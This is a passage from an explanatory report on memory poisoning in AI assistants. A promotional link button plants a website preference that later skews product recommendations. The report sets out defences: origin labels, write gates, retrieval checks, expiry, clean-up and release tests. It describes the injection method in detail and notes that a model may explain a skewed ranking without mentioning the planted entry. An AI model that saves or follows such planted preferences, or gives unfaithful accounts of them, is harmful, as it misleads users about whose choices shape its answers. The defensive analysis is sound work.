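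Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them. They hadn't planned this comparison, and ranking helpfulness isn't quite the same as estimating influence, since a person can know that something swayed them and still not find it helpful. None of the summaries came from a poisoned assistant. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Maren would trace her liking for Tallowmere to an answer she read three weeks ago.

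In the planned part of the experiment, AI summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews than after them. If the same holds for recommendations, a warning below the ranking comes too late to prevent a first impression. The provider should produce the ranking without the suspect memory entry and show the warning above the answer.

Reviews could still change people's minds after they had read an AI summary, so a late correction may still help. But it has to give Maren something to compare, which "This answer may have been affected by a memory" doesn't do. A better warning for an old answer would explain that Tallowmere's entry was in use and offer to rank the payroll products again without it.

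The warning could read: "A preference for tallowmere.example may not have come from you. Many accounts recently received the same request through links. We have stopped using this preference. Do you want to keep it?" This wording doesn't accuse Tallowmere, and it makes clear that the entry has no effect for now. If Maren doesn't answer, the entry stays out of use, because she shouldn't have to act quickly to protect herself from something the provider already suspects.

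Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This may reveal an obvious planted instruction, but it isn't a reliable test. The model explaining the ranking has the same poisoned entry in its context, and it can give a plausible reason based on Tallowmere's features without mentioning the entry.

### Letting users pick their sources

A provider can avoid many of these questions by giving users a dedicated place to choose sources. Google Search does this for news with its Preferred Sources setting. The user searches for a publication and selects it, and Google then shows its relevant articles more often in the Top Stories section, alongside articles from other publications.

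Google launched the feature in the United States and India in August 2025. In December 2025 it began extending it to English-language users worldwide and reported that people had picked nearly 90,000 different sources. That figure is almost a year old and counts sources rather than people, so it doesn't show how many users have opened the setting.

Publishers promote the feature openly. At the end of its article on memory poisoning, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, TechRadar asks readers to add the site as a preferred source. This has the same aim as Tallowmere's button, but the reader knows what the publisher is asking for. Google lets publishers link to the page where readers choose preferred sources, with the publication already filled in, but the reader still has to select it.

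A chat assistant could have a similar list. The model should be able to read it but not change it, and users should be able to add sources only on the provider's own settings page. If a link opens that page with Tallowmere filled in, Maren should still have to select it, or the list would have the same flaw as auto-submit. The provider should also stop other websites from embedding the page, because a site could make it invisible and trick her into clicking on it.

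With such a list, the gate could refuse source preferences from links without taking a useful option away from honest websites. A site that wants its readers to remember it can send them to the list, and if Maren types that she prefers a certain site, the assistant can offer to open the list for her. The assistant would also have much less need to interrupt her during conversations.

There is some evidence that people like making such decisions once, in advance. FENCE, a system built by Xu, Ding and colleagues, lets users choose categories of information that the assistant should keep out of memory, then applies these rules to later conversations unless the user makes an exception. The categories came from 179 cases in which people had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. Fifteen participants tried both FENCE and the conventional approach of managing memories afterwards.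 They found the rules more usable and trustworthy, and valued deciding at the start instead of dealing with each disclosure separately.

The study was small, and every participant had already wanted an assistant not to keep something. It was also about private information rather than promotion. But a rule such as "never save a preference for a website unless I add it to my list" would work in much the same way.

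Many users will never open the list of preferred sources, but an empty list gives no source an advantage. Neglecting a page for reviewing saved memories does more harm, because Tallowmere's entry can then stay in use for years.

The provider also has to decide how the assistant should treat a source the user adds. If Maren adds Tallowmere because its tax guides are clear, she may want the assistant to cite those guides but still expect a fair comparison when she asks about payroll software. Google's setting mostly avoids this problem because it affects which news articles people see. An assistant's list could have separate options for citing a site and recommending its products, with only the first on by default.

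## Limiting and removing preferences already saved

The write gate doesn't check preferences that the assistant saved before the gate existed, and it misses some later ones because they are mislabeled. The provider can still keep these preferences out of answers. Once it knows about a campaign, it can also find and remove the entries that the campaign planted.

### Whether a preference should count for this question

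When Maren asks which payroll software to buy, the memory system looks for saved entries related to her question and adds them to the model's context. A related entry can still be misleading. Lin and colleagues give the example of a former policy, which is relevant to a review of past decisions but shouldn't guide current work. Microsoft advises treating retrieved memories as candidates and checking them again for relevance, freshness and tampering.

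For a source preference, the check can depend on who chose the source and what the user is asking:

| Who chose the source | Ordinary question | Comparison of products | Health, money or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, explicitly | Use | Use if the choice covers recommendations | Use as the user chose, and show it |
| Unknown (no origin label) | Use | Leave out | Leave out |
| A link or web page | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

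An explicit choice means the user added the source to their list, approved it in a confirmation, or typed the preference in a session with no link text. If a question fits several columns, the assistant applies the strictest one. Maren's question compares products and concerns money, so it gives no weight to an unlabelled preference for Tallowmere.

A model has to sort the questions, and it should be given only the question, not the saved preferences. It will make mistakes, but wrongly treating a question as a money question does less harm than the opposite mistake, because Maren only gets one answer without a preference she might have liked. The provider can therefore instruct the model to choose the stricter column when in doubt.

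"No weight" has to mean that the entry stays out of the context. A provider can't set a language model to count a sentence half as much, and telling the model to disregard it may not work. The check has to run before any web search, because ChatGPT, for example, may use remembered details to word its searches. It also has to run again for every message. If Maren first asks how to file receipts and then asks about payroll software, an entry that was acceptable for the first question shouldn't still be in the context for the second.

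### Tests of checks at retrieval

Most published checks at this stage judge a memory's text or give it a score. The retrieval screen in Torres and colleagues' AM-Sentry defence removes entries that contain hidden instructions. Its good results at the strictest setting include the effect of a check on saving, which can't help with entries already saved.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the drawbacks of such a check when nobody is attacking. The memory system retrieved the ten entries most similar to each question, and a model then judged each entry separately, answering TRUST or DROP. The model saw neither the question nor the message that the entry came from. The test used five long conversations from a public dataset, 255 questions and three runs.

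The check dropped 2.2% of the entries it judged. Because each question drew on ten entries, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind review of 50 dropped entries found that the content justified dropping only two. The check increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 3%.

Accuracy barely changed (+0.6 percentage points, 95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). But the questions in this dataset are about facts from the conversations, so the test wouldn't show whether an assistant had stopped respecting someone's preferences.

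A similar check applied to messages before saving blocked only 0.4% of them. Bhowmik notes that a check at saving processes the whole message once, whereas a check at retrieval processes a short extract repeatedly. The two checks also used different prompts, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

The main alternative to dropping saved memories is to rank them lower. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, recommends doing this to memories from less trusted sources. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a ranking that scored each memory by its similarity to the question, plus a bonus if it came from a trusted source. This did no better than having no defence (p = 0.80). Screening memories by content also did no better, refusing none of 360 poisoned memories.

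According to the paper, the bonus had no usable setting. Suppose, for example, that all the memories about accounting have similarity scores between 0.60 and 0.70. A bonus of 0.01 would rarely change their order, while any bonus above 0.10 would put every trusted memory ahead of every untrusted one. In Maren's case, ranking fails because she has so few memories about accounting that Tallowmere's entry will be in the top ten even if it ranks last among them.

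A rule based on origin labels avoids these problems because ordinary code can apply it without judging the wording. It won't drop a preference for metric units by mistake, but it depends entirely on the labels. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on product recommendations.

### Showing which memory the assistant used

ChatGPT has shown the memories behind an answer since at least June 2026. When an answer draws on personal context, a "Sources" list may appear below it, which can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. OpenAI says users may be able to correct or delete a saved memory from this list.

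The list disappears when someone shares a conversation through a link. If Maren sends her payroll comparison to a business partner, the partner sees the ranking without any sign that a memory contributed to it.

The list may also leave out some of what shaped the answer. A provider can make it more complete by logging every entry that its code adds to the context. Tracing sources is harder when a background process has written a profile from dozens of chats, because one sentence in the profile may draw on several messages. The provider then needs to record which messages each claim came from.

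Even a complete list of what the model received doesn't show what changed the ranking. To test whether an entry did, the provider can generate the answer several times with and without it. If Tallowmere comes first in nine of ten answers with the entry and three of ten without it, the entry probably matters. Running this test for every question would take too much computation, but it is reasonable when an investigator wants to know how much harm a campaign did.

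### When memories should expire

Assistants differ in how long they keep memories. According to Microsoft's help page on Copilot memory, saved memories last until the user deletes them, but Copilot may update or discard details it inferred from chats. Copilot also keeps summaries drawn from emails, chats and meetings for as long as the source is available, and gives the user links to it, according to itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice.

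A provider can also make memories count for less as they age. Sunil and colleagues designed a system that lowers trust scores over time and removes old entries with low scores. However, in their test with Gemini, every saved entry started with a perfect score, so a planted entry would have the same score as a harmless one of the same age.

Fading is also slow. If an entry's weight halves every 90 days, the weight after *t* days is:

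weight = 0.5^(t/90)

Five weeks after Maren clicked the button, Tallowmere's entry would still have 76% of its original weight. It would take about 300 days to fall below 10%. Schneider adds that fading can help an attacker, because the attacker's newer entries may outweigh older ones the user wanted.

A fixed expiry date for unlabelled source preferences seems better. The provider could delete them after six months unless the user states them again. Using a preference in an answer shouldn't extend the period, or Maren would renew Tallowmere's entry whenever she asked about tax. Preferences she chose explicitly can stay until she removes them.

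### Why deleting the saved line may not be enough

Suppose Maren finds "Prefers tallowmere.example for accounting questions" and deletes it. The prompt from the link is still in her chat history, where a background process like ChatGPT's could find it and produce the same preference again. OpenAI tells users to remove a saved memory by deleting both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They also have to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source of the memory.

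In both ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, deleting a chat doesn't delete memories saved from it. Someone who clears their history after clicking a strange link may therefore delete the chat that shows where a saved preference came from, while the preference itself stays in memory.

The provider can mark the link text so that neither recall nor the background process reads it again. This is better than deleting the whole chat, which also contains Maren's own questions. The provider then has to deal with summaries that already include the claim.

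Lin and colleagues report that deleting a few messages can erase many memories. A system called LinEra records every message that the memory writer had as input and treats them all as sources of the resulting entry. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the writer summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked on four messages at a time. Scores on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message windows.

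Those scores come from a test in which the system hadn't yet rebuilt the lost memories. A provider should rebuild them from the remaining messages, so that the assistant forgets the claim about Tallowmere but still remembers that Maren has nine employees. The test also suggests that memory writers should work from short passages, so that later clean-up removes much less legitimate information.

If the provider knows the date of the attack, it can also restore an earlier snapshot of the whole memory, as Schneider suggests. For Maren, this would erase five weeks of legitimate memories. It could also bring back something she has deleted since the snapshot, so Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to leave out anything the user deleted later.

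Maren's own questions about Tallowmere are harder to classify. After the assistant recommended it, she may have typed "how do I import my staff list into Tallowmere?" The planted entry led to the question, but she wrote it herself and may now use the product. The provider should keep the fact that she asked but must not infer a preference from it.

To test a clean-up, a provider can compare two groups of test accounts. It opens the link in one group and then runs the clean-up, and it never uses the link in the other. If the clean-up worked, the assistant should put Tallowmere first equally often in both groups. With 100 answers per group, chance can easily produce a difference of 10 percentage points, so the test needs a thousand or more answers per group.

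### An invented incident

Suppose a provider started recording origin labels in February, switched on its write gate in May, and began counting source preferences across users in June. Tallowmere stood out almost immediately. All figures here are invented.

| Time | What the provider does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June, 09:00 | Finds the button on Tallowmere's site and keeps a copy | It has the prompt and its fingerprint |
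| 8 June, 11:00 | Searches saved entries for the link label and the fingerprint | 3,700 accounts |
| 8 June, 11:30 | Searches for the same preference without a label | 300 accounts |
| 8 June, 12:00 | Suspends the entries in all 4,000 accounts | They no longer affect answers |
| 9–10 June | Follows the stored records from the link prompts to summaries | It rebuilds 2,600 summaries |
| 11 June | Compares old chats in the 300 accounts with the prompt | 180 match |
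| 12 June | Tells all 4,000 users | They can restore or delete the entry |
| 12 September | Deletes suspended entries that nobody restored | The clean-up ends |

Searching by label rather than by name alone avoided suspending the preferences of 220 other users who had typed that they like Tallowmere.

The provider suspends entries before deleting them because the first search may be wrong, and a suspended entry is easy to restore. Suspending an entry also preserves its links to the messages it came from, which the provider needs to find the summaries. Like entries in the holding area, suspended entries need a deletion date, and users should be able to delete them immediately.

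The notice should give the text of the entry and the date the assistant saved it. If the provider has recorded which entries the assistant used for each answer, the notice can also link to the answers that used this entry. Maren would then see that her payroll comparison was among them. If she restores the preference, the system should record it as her own choice, with the date.

### What the missing labels cost

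The provider found the 3,700 labelled accounts with one search. For the other 300, it had to search the stored chats. In 180 of those accounts, it found a message identical to Tallowmere's prompt, which is good evidence that the user didn't write it, whether it came through a link or was copied and pasted.

That left 120 accounts. In 70 of them the user had deleted the chat, and in the other 50 the chats contained no matching prompt. Suppose that 80 of these 120 preferences were planted and 40 were real. The provider can't tell which are which without asking the users, and perhaps a quarter of them will answer.

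| What the provider does with the 120 | Real preferences lost | Planted preferences left active |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends them until the user answers | 30 | 0 |
| Leaves them active until the user answers | 0 | 60 |

Suspending them is better because people can restate a preference they miss, but probably won't notice a planted one. Still, 30 people lose a preference they had asked for. If all 4,000 accounts had lacked labels and the proportions had stayed the same, 1,600 would have remained undecided and 400 people would have lost a real preference.

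The missing records also make summaries harder to find. The program can trace a labelled entry by following references from one record to the next, but for an unlabelled one it has to search the user's chats and summaries for Tallowmere. This exposes much more private text and misses any summary that describes the company without naming it. Schneider describes the same difficulty with an agent that summarises emails for weeks without recording their source. When the agent starts to behave oddly, finding the email responsible may be impossible.

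### What an organisation can reconstruct

A business whose employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot can't search Microsoft's systems in this way. It has to rely on the records Microsoft gives it, chiefly the MemoryUpdated entries in its audit logs. In June 2026, Microsoft wrote that analysts can find these entries in Defender and Sentinel, its security products.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether memory actions are logged. In May 2026, Microsoft's help page stated that they generate no audit log entries in Purview, its compliance product. The April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* lists no field for memory either. Microsoft may have added the record in between, or it may appear only in some products. An organisation can check by having a test user save a memory and then looking for the record.

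Suppose the record is there and an employee has clicked Tallowmere's link. An investigator could work through four steps:

1. Find the click in the link logs, say at 10:02.
2. Look for a MemoryUpdated record shortly afterwards, say at 10:03.
3. Retrieve the prompt and the answer from the employee's mailbox with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and compliance searches.
4. Retrieve the saved memory, which Copilot keeps in a hidden folder among the employee's contacts.

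The investigator needs the mailbox because the audit logs record that an interaction took place but not its text (davidrobbins, 2026, *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*). According to Microsoft, the logs also flag injections in files that Copilot read and prompts meant to get round its safeguards. A polite request to remember a website would probably trigger neither flag.

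Together, the four records are good circumstantial evidence that the link planted the memory, but they don't show which later answers the memory influenced. Microsoft's stated goal is to make memories traceable from the source content to their effect on later interactions.

Legal holds, which normally stop an organisation's data from being deleted, don't cover Copilot memories, according to davidrobbins. If an employee deletes a planted memory before an investigator exports it, its text may be lost. To address this, Microsoft (2026) planned a feature that keeps past versions of memory items, and its August roadmap listed the feature for release in September. Administrators can remove a planted memory, but they have to delete it separately from the chat it came from.

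ChatGPT's consumer version offers a different set of records:

| Question | Microsoft 365 Copilot, for an investigator | ChatGPT, for the user |
|---|---|---|
| When did memory change? | MemoryUpdated, where available | Version history, on some plans and platforms |
| What does it contain now? | Saved and inferred memories, through eDiscovery | Saved memories and a summary that may omit details |
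| Which prompt led to the entry? | Likely match by time | The user can look through old chats |
| Which answers used it? | No documented record | Sources below an answer, possibly incomplete |

So Maren can see something about her payroll answer that a company's investigator apparently can't see about an employee's. But she has to think to look, and she has no link logs showing where the preference came from. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. After that, if Maren has deleted both the entry and the chat, she probably can't find out that Tallowmere was responsible for the preference.

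## Weighing protection against personalisation

A provider could end memory poisoning by switching memory off, so whether a more complicated defence is worthwhile depends on how much memory helps users. It also depends on which memories help, because the write gate blocks source preferences far more often than facts such as the size of Maren's shop.

### What memory adds

OpenAI reports large improvements between versions of ChatGPT's memory. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 version to 82.8% with the 2026 version, and the rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. These figures compare old memory with new memory on tasks that a model can't do well without memory, so they don't show how much users gain from having memory at all.

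*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer. Its 87 participants supplied a profile of personal memories and questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none, and participants chose the answer they preferred.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
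|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers kept only the 15 questions per person on which memory changed the answer most, so the table doesn't represent everyday use. Ten participants repeated some of the choices three days later and picked the same side only 68% of the time. Preferences also differed greatly between models. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

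Gains were modest in other tests. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a memory file raised an agent's score on preferences about its replies from 56.6% to 62.9%. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) studied a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from a wearable device. Users tended to feel better understood but didn't rate its recommendations as better, and neither difference was statistically significant.

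OpenAI's examples suggest which memories are worth having. ChatGPT finds a flash trigger that fits the user's underwater camera, plans a trip around wildlife photography and strong air conditioning, and looks for takeaway food near the user's home. These tasks require knowing the user's equipment, interests and location, but not which websites or companies to trust, so a gate that is strict only about source preferences would not affect them.

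### Memories that users asked for

Direct commands accounted for 4% to 5% of memory updates in the two audits of ChatGPT described earlier. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella reports that such commands accounted for 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users. That analysis is informal, and its sample probably overlaps with the one in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*.

A memory that nobody requested can still be welcome. Garimella found that about 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But when Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what the assistant remembered about them. They thought memory helped build a relationship with the assistant, but they wanted to see and control more of what it saved.

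Inferred preferences are also less reliable. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), GPT-5 models were only 40% to 55% accurate at inferring preferences from hints. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 memory systems and found that every type remembered preferences much better when users stated them explicitly than when they mentioned them in passing. A gate that rejects inferred source preferences will therefore block many guesses that would have been wrong anyway.

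*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that only 25 of its 80 participants had ever asked ChatGPT to remember something. This weakens the case for a strict gate that refuses wanted memories on the grounds that users can retype the request, because most of these participants had never made such a request.

### How memory can make answers worse

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had known the right answer switched to the one the user's belief implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation in its context, and 41.2% of the time with notes from the memory system Mem0 instead. The increase on science questions was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

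Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that memory systems save the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the user's belief was right, memory helped just as strongly, correcting 72% to 87% of wrong answers to the moral questions. Models apparently defer to a saved belief whether or not it is correct. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) also found more of this deference with memory. The average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it.

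Models are also bad at leaving out irrelevant memories. In one setting of *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant saved preference 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for the models. All ten models in *BenchPreS* (2026) could recall every preference tested but struggled to judge when to apply them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories by subject before giving them to the model. This simple change reduced leakage into unrelated answers by only 8.8% on average.

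*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for Tallowmere's entry. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using fixed search results. When a model's context included a memory that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. One line can therefore have a large effect once it is in memory. However, Hagar put the memories there directly and measured citations in an open research system, so the result doesn't show that a button would succeed in ChatGPT or that Maren would buy different software.

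The size of that effect is also a reason to keep source preferences as a feature. If Maren really wants her assistant to favour the tax office's website, a single sentence should be enough.

### Prefilled prompts that don't need memory

Many prefilled prompts are useful and have nothing to do with memory. Software documentation often has an "Open in ChatGPT" or "Open in Claude" button, whose prompt typically tells the assistant to read the page so the developer can ask questions about it. The prompt is needed for only one conversation, as with the recipe buttons, budget links and browser shortcuts described earlier. The gate can still save what the developer types herself, such as the version of a library her project uses.

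A few uses would be more convenient if links could write to memory. A language school might send students a link that starts a lesson and tells the assistant to remember their level, though a student can state her level in a few words. An employer might use a link to save its house style, but it can put those rules in the organisation's settings.

The hardest case is probably accessibility. For example, a dyslexia charity might publish a link containing a request for short sentences in all future answers. The people who need this setting may find it harder than most users to retype the request. As with the list of preferred sources, the provider could let the charity link to a settings page where the user only has to confirm the choice.

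### Comparing four policies

The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose a provider's users start one million sessions from links in a month, and in 20,000 of them the link contains a request to remember something. Of those requests, 19,000 are promotional and 1,000 are ones the users want. If the assistant asks for confirmation, users approve all the requests they want and decline 60% of the promotional ones.

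The provider could also put every request in the holding area and ask only users who bring it up, for example by typing "yes, remember that". Suppose 500 of the users who want the memory do this, and so do 380 of the other users, who again decline 60% of the time when asked.

| Policy | Planted preferences | Wanted memories lost | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save silently | 19,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
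| Ask everyone | 7,600 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Hold, and ask those who bring it up | 152 | 500 | 880 |

Asking every user takes 20 questions for each wanted memory saved, and it still lets through 7,600 planted preferences. That count is probably somewhat too high, because some of those users will have read the dialog and decided they like the site, so the preference is their own.

To rank the policies, the provider has to decide how bad a planted preference is. Let a lost memory cost 1, a question 0.1 and a planted preference *h*:

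total cost = *h* × planted + lost + 0.1 × questions

| Policy | *h* = 0.02 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save silently | 380 | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| Refuse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ask everyone | 2,152 | 9,600 | 78,000 |
| Hold, and ask those who bring it up | 591 | 740 | 2,108 |

Saving silently is best only when *h* is below about 0.03, as it might be for a preference for metric units. Holding is best from there to about 2.7, and refusing is best above that.

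The choice between refusing and holding Tallowmere's entry depends on how well people understand the approval dialog, which a provider can test. Here *h* is surely more than 10, because retyping a sentence takes Maren ten seconds and the wrong payroll software could trouble her for years. At that value the calculation seems to favour refusing outright, but it counts all 152 approvals under the holding policy as planted, even though those users brought up the request themselves and then approved a dialog naming the site. If only 15 of them misunderstood, the total for holding at *h* = 10 falls to 738, which is lower than the total for refusing.

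The mix of requests matters more than the quality of the dialog. With 19,000 promotional requests and 1,000 wanted ones, asking everyone gives a loss of 2,000 from the questions alone. Refusing every request gives a loss of only 1,000, so it is better than asking even if users decline every promotional request. But suppose half of the 20,000 requests are wanted and users decline 90% of the promotional ones. With *h* = 1, the loss is then 3,000 for asking everyone, about 5,500 for holding, and 10,000 for either refusing or saving silently.

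No provider has published its real mix. A provider that labels link text could estimate its own by reviewing a few hundred link prompts that contain a request to remember something and surveying some of the users who clicked the links.

### Settings for different users

A setting that suits Maren may be too loose for a journalist with confidential sources, a finance director who approves payments or someone whose former partner sends them links. Piet and colleagues tested stronger protection on an email assistant, using planted memories designed to steal personal data. Without a defence, up to 85% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5-mini and up to 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four defences reduced these rates to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, and the strictest stopped every attack. The defences also made the assistant less useful, by widely varying amounts, and for some tasks the loss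 was prohibitive.

This supports offering different settings instead of looking for one that suits everybody:

| Setting | Consumer | Workplace | User at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in a link | Fill the box, show the source and wait | The same | Open in a temporary chat that can't write memory |
| Source preference from a link | Hold; ask if the user brings it up | Refuse | Refuse |
| Source preference the user types | Save | Save if the employer allows it | Save only through the settings page |
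| Background extraction | On for facts and style | Employer decides | Off |
| Record of memory changes | User can see it | User and security staff can see it | User gets a notice of every change |

For a user at high risk, a temporary chat is better than blocking link prompts, because people can still paste the prompts. The losses in the last column matter. An assistant without background extraction will forget many useful things, so users should decide whether to turn this mode on and be able to turn it off.

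In a workplace, the employer can accept some of those losses on behalf of its staff. Microsoft lets organisations control personalisation from memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot with an organisation-wide policy. If the employer wants the assistant to prefer certain suppliers, it should put them on a list clearly marked as the employer's. Writing them into the assistant's memory for each employee would leave employees with preferences they never chose, which is the same problem Tallowmere causes.

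### The provider's own interests

Memory is good for an AI provider's business. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that "the more you use it, the more useful it becomes". A user who has spent two years teaching an assistant about her bakery also has a reason not to switch to a competitor, although tools for importing memories make switching easier. A product team that has to increase use will therefore tend to want to save more memories and ask users fewer questions before saving them.

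A provider's own tests may also overstate the benefit of memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, language models judging answers chose those that used memory substantially more often than users did. A provider that relies on automatic judges will probably overestimate how much a stricter gate on what is saved would worsen its answers. It should have users compare answers without telling them which ones used memory.

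A provider that sells advertising or placement has a more complicated interest. Tallowmere's button gets the company free promotion that the provider could charge for, so the provider has a commercial reason to block it, which in this case also protects Maren. But the provider also gains if Tallowmere pays for a better position in the answer, and if Maren doesn't know about the payment, that ranking is no better for her than a planted one.

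Memory is also useful for choosing advertisements. Garimella points out that it contains much of the information found in an advertising profile, such as what someone is trying to buy or is worried about. Garimella raises this as a question for research and doesn't claim that any provider uses memory this way.

The gate should treat sponsored text like text from a web page, so that an advertisement in the chat can't become a memory. Staff who sell advertising should have no say in which sources the campaign detector flags, and paying customers should not be exempt from it. When payment affects a recommendation, the assistant should disclose this separately from the user's own preferences. Otherwise an advertiser could benefit from an explanation such as "because you trust Tallowmere".

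### An acceptance test

Before releasing a new memory system, the provider should decide which results would stop the release. The limits below are proposals, and a provider may have good reasons to choose others.

| Measure | Test before launch | Block the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences per thousand attempts | Open promotional test links in test accounts, in every client | The rate for links could be above 1 |
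| Wanted memories lost | Have volunteers type facts and preferences that they want saved | More than 2% of requests fail |
| Questions per user | Run a trial with volunteers for several weeks | The average is above one a month, or volunteers approve more than 10% of planted entries |
| Time to detect a campaign | Add invented proposals to a copy of the real counts | A campaign with ten proposals a week goes unnoticed for four weeks |

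The words "could be above 1" matter because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The provider therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no planted preferences to show that the rate is below one per thousand. The attempts should use many different prompts, since repeating one prompt 3,000 times reveals little about how the assistant handles others.

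An average can also hide a failure on one route. If the website passes every test but the desktop app fails to label links, the combined pass rate may still look fine if few tests used the app. Labelling is ordinary code and should work every time, so a single link prompt that reaches the model without its label should block the release.

Pasted prompts need a separate limit because the gate often can't recognise them, and a limit of one per thousand would probably block every release. A more realistic condition is that the new system saves no more of them than the old one. For any planted entries that get through, the provider should compare answers with and without them, as Hagar did, and block the release if the entries change answers about health, money or safety.

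The 2% limit on lost memories should apply separately to facts, style and source preferences. Suppose volunteers type 900 facts and 100 source preferences, and the gate saves all the facts but blocks 15 of the source preferences. The overall loss is only 1.5%, but people who want to choose their own sources would find the feature unreliable.

After launch, the provider no longer knows which preferences people wanted, so it has to measure indirectly. It can keep opening new test links in its own accounts every week. It can also show a random sample of users one of their saved source preferences and ask whether they recognise it as their own. The question won't identify people who have come to believe they chose Tallowmere, but a rise in the share who answer no would be a clear warning.

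The provider can estimate how quickly it detects real campaigns by using the past counts for each one it finds to measure the time from the first proposal to the alarm. This estimate leaves out campaigns it never finds. The provider could get some idea of how many it misses by searching the public web for summary buttons and checking whether the detector flagged their domains.

If any of these measures exceeds its limit after launch, the provider can stop using source preferences in answers until it has fixed the fault, except for those users added on the settings page. The rest of memory can stay on, so Maren's assistant would still remember that she has nine employees. Someone outside the product team should have the authority to make this decision, because the product team has to increase use and will usually have a reason to delay.
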